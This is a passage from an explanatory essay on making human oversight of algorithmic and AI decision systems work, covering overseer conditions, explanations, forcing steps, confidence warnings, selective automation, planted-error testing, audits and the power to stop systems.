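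Green concludes that an agency should repair an algorithm that needs frequent overrides, or stop using it. That is right for a system like Robodebt, whose design was wrong. It is too strict for a system that fails only on cases it can identify, because the agency can send those cases to people. Green also cites a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. So people can sometimes provide the oversight that the rules rely on, and whether they do depends largely on their working conditions.

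### What an overseer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy law within the EU's own institutions, describes these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The table pairs five of them with cases where they were missing.

| What the overseer needs | A case without it |
|---|---|
| Information | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX knew too little about software that pushed the plane's nose down, which contributed to two fatal crashes |
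| Competence | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence |
| Time | Social media moderators had seconds to judge each post that software had flagged |
| Authority | An advisory group on the algorithm that set UK exam grades in 2020 had no power to change how it was used |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above |

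The Polish case shows why meeting one condition is not enough. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Even with plenty of time, an adviser whose manager had told her not to change the category would have hesitated to do so.

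*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the first condition into three. The information must reach the overseer, she must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. Suppose a sepsis model starts to miss patients over 85. The evidence may sit in a log that no clinician can open, or on a dashboard among 40 other charts. If a doctor does see it, she may assume that those patients were just sicker that month. A better dashboard would only make the evidence easier to notice.

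Reviewers' time is the easiest condition to assess before a system goes live. If an office expects 300 recommendations a day and a proper check takes five minutes, it needs 25 hours of checking a day, or more than three full-time reviewers. If it assigns only one, most recommendations will get less than a proper check.

If a second reviewer is added, each reviewer may leave the oversight to the other. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system in which two people were formally responsible for oversight. The EDPS suggests having two people judge a case without seeing each other's answers. This prevents one from copying the other, but both can still make the same mistake if they have seen the same recommendation.

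### Do explanations help?

Designers often add explanations to AI advice so that people can tell good advice from bad. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments in which people chose between set answers. People given AI advice with an explanation did much better than people with no help (g = 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only slightly better than people given the advice alone (g = 0.09, 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of people given only the advice, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

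Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated how likely each study's methods were to bias its result. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference to the gain, whether it listed the most important factors, showed similar past cases or described what would have changed the answer.

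These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they do not show whether explanations help people catch errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people that tested this. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out the answer alone.

Designers can use that condition as a guide. In the car loan example, an explanation that the applicant lost 15 points for an unpaid debt lets the employee check one record and see that the name matches but the date of birth does not. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows a radiologist where the software found something suspicious, but she still has to read the image to know whether the software was right. An explanation that is easy to read but hard to check may do harm. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants,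 and wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate.

### Making people think first

Another remedy is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think about a case before they can accept the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first.

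| Correct choice of ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think first more than tripled their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did far better on those questions. Across all questions, it made almost no difference. The figures imply that it lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, presumably because people also rejected some good advice.

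That estimate is rough, but it shows the same trade-off as human review. A forcing step that raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five.

Later results have been mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists forcing steps among the methods with a positive effect. But *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing step failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect in that study, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues, described earlier, also scored no higher when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion.

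People also dislike these steps, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. The article quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate them better than ordinary users would. That may be true for a few serious decisions a day, but by the fiftieth routine alert of a shift, a nurse who must type her own assessment first will probably enter whatever clears the prompt.

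### Warning lights for doubtful advice

A forcing step slows people down on every case, whereas a warning could direct their attention to the cases that need it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who had earlier planted errors in GPT-4o's advice to physicians in Pakistan, tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

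Three LLMs from different companies supplied the ratings. According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the planned models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the raters was also the model that gave the advice. The light would be red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

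This is one of the more promising results on oversight, because the warning takes seconds to read and the physicians already had training in using LLMs. However, the score covers all six cases, so it does not show how much of the gain came from rejecting the errors. The physicians also received both parts of the warning together, so the general accuracy figure may have contributed to the gain, since wording alone can matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute tested the same kind of information in two forms and found that stressing the AI's risk of error worked better than stressing its accuracy.

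The larger uncertainty is what happens when the models share a mistake. The researchers put the errors into the advice, so GPT-5.1 did not have to recognise a mistake of its own. In ordinary use, models that learned from similar texts may all follow the same outdated guideline. Suppose an LLM makes 100 wrong recommendations and each of three judges misses 20% of them. All three judges will approve about one wrong recommendation if they miss errors independently, but 20 if they always miss the same ones.

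The physician sees the same green light either way, and may check less carefully because of it. A hospital can estimate the danger by collecting past recommendations that turned out to be wrong and counting how many would have received a green light. It should use the system's real mistakes, because invented mistakes may be easier for other models to spot.

### Leaving the reliable cases to the system

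A system that can identify its doubtful answers can pass those cases to a person and decide the rest itself, an approach called selective automation. Researchers call it "learning to defer" when a program learns from past cases which ones to pass on. The MASAI trial's sorting of mammograms by risk was a milder form, since a radiologist still read every one.

The simplest rule is to send a person every case in which the system's confidence is below a set level. A better rule also takes into account whether the person is less likely to make an error. Let s be the system's chance of error on a case, h the person's chance of error on it, L the cost of an error and c the cost of the person's time. The system should send the case to the person if (s − h) × L is greater than c. For example, if the software has low confidence on a blurred scan and a radiologist cannot read it either, the hospital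 should repeat the scan instead of asking the radiologist to guess.

Suppose a benefits office has 800 routine claims and 200 unusual ones. The system gets 1% of the routine claims and 20% of the unusual ones wrong, while staff get 3% and 10% wrong. Each error costs $500 and each review costs $20. Reviewing an unusual claim saves an average of (0.20 − 0.10) × $500, or $50, which is more than the review costs. Reviewing routine claims would cost $20 each and raise the error rate from 1% to 3%.

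| Who decides | Errors on routine claims | Errors on unusual claims | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System decides everything | 8 | 40 | $24,000 |
| Staff decide everything | 24 | 20 | $42,000 |
| Staff decide only the unusual claims | 8 | 20 | $18,000 |

Dividing the work gives 28 errors, compared with 48 for the system alone and 44 for the staff alone. This human-AI synergy depends on the system sorting the claims correctly, but not on anyone spotting a mistake in its advice. The EDPS warns that designers often assume a system will hand over unusual cases, though many systems have no mechanism for doing so. For example, an eligibility program should alert a person when a claimant's declared income conflicts with official records, but Robodebt treated that conflict as a debt.

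The staff's job also gets harder, because only the difficult claims are left. Their error rate rises from 4.4% to 10%, although they are no worse at deciding any given kind of claim. A manager comparing the two figures may wrongly conclude that the staff are getting careless. If she still expects each person to decide as many claims an hour as before, they really will make more mistakes.

Staff also get less practice. They now see 200 claims instead of 1,000, and rarely see an ordinary one to compare with the strange ones. If this raised their error rate on unusual claims from 10% to 16%, a review would save $20, the same as it costs. Above 16%, the office would automate those claims too under the rule, because staff would have lost the skill that justified keeping them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", in which designers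 automate what they can and leave people with an arbitrary set of the hardest tasks. An office can slow this decline by giving staff some routine claims each week, which also provides an independent check on the system's decisions.

### Can people keep doing the work?

Most experiments on oversight last an hour or two, but real overseers do the job for months. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant provided to the 159 students in a statistics course. Each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on its behavior.

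The tutors had enough time and freedom, but they found the work repetitive and could not see whether their feedback changed anything. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". After two months, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' feedback.

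The filter made the work more interesting for some, and sharing conversations gave the tutors a sense of community. All but one also felt more competent than before. But the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, because the assistant did not keep changing in response. They also had no agreed standard for a good answer. One tutor noticed that they had criticised one conversation for a fault and another for the opposite fault. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss it, but someone in charge has to set the standard.

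The study covered eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, with little at stake, so it can identify problems but not measure how common they are. Invisible results are probably a problem elsewhere too, though. For example, a nurse who reports a bad sepsis alert and never hears what happened has little reason to report the next one.

Larger trials could measure how oversight changes over time, but few do. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with changes in people's behaviour as they kept using an algorithm. They propose starting and stopping the algorithm at random times for different people. Comparing experienced users with first-time users would show whether people become too trusting, start to ignore alerts or learn when the system is reliable.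 Comparing people who have just lost the algorithm with people who never had it would show whether using it had weakened or improved their skills.

### Testing the overseers

An organisation can plant errors to test whether its reviewers catch them. Airport security does this with threat image projection, in which software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times. The screener learns immediately whether she found each one. The tests keep her alert, give her practice at recognising rare threats and produce a record of how many she catches.

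A hospital could test a reviewer by planting incorrect recommendations among the real ones, as long as it stops the planted ones before they affect a patient. If she catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her measured detection rate is 60%, though her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 45% to 75%. The hospital should also count how many correct recommendations she rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 50 errors.

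Planted errors are an imperfect measure of how well reviewers catch real ones. Reviewers who know about the tests may look harder than usual, which is good for patients as long as the tests continue. The planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones. A fair test would reuse mistakes the system has made, including cases where it should have raised an alert but did not.

Audits examine what happened in real cases. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. Some official guidance treats such high agreement as a sign that nobody is really deciding, but Green objects that requiring more overrides does not help if people override the wrong cases. An auditor should take random samples of both accepted and overridden recommendations and ask independent experts to judge the original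 evidence without seeing the recommendation. The auditor should then compare the experts' answers with what later happened.

The samples must be large enough to catch rare errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong, an auditor who checks 100 decisions has a 37% chance of finding no errors. She needs to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the errors fall mainly on a group that makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample of 300 will include only about six people from that group. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, so the organisation also needs a way to reopen the cases it did not sample.

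### Appeals and the power to stop

People affected by a decision often know facts that no overseer has. The woman who was refused a car loan, for example, knows that the debt is not hers. But Green argues that a right to human review leaves people to seek a review after they have been harmed, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Even when someone requests a review, the reviewer may be poor at judging the algorithm's decision.

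Appeals are more useful if an organisation treats each successful one as evidence about other cases. When a tribunal rejects a debt because the program averaged someone's income, the agency should search for every debt calculated the same way and correct those too.

Someone must have the power to act on the findings of the tests, audits and appeals. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single decisions from oversight of the whole system and of its compliance with the rules. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one report, while a clinical lead who sees a pattern of errors suspends the software for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, but they also need to know when to do so.

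An organisation should decide before launch what would make it stop using the system, while nobody has a failing project to defend. A hospital might decide to suspend its sepsis alert if fewer than one alert in ten is correct for two months running, or if an audit finds that the model misses twice as many cases in one group of patients as in another. The organisation should also name the person who makes that decision and protect them from pressure by the department that bought the software.

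Before a government agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to explain in writing why it needs the algorithm and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Public review can become a formality too, and reviewers cannot foresee how a system will drift. But requiring evidence would have exposed the flaw in a plan that gave each reviewer 20 seconds per case.

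Stopping a system also requires another way to do the work. Michigan's unemployment agency laid off hundreds of fraud investigators when it introduced MiDAS, which made it harder to return the work to people. A hospital can test its fallback by switching off the software on one ward for a planned day, with extra staff on hand, and checking whether the nurses still notice which patients are getting worse.
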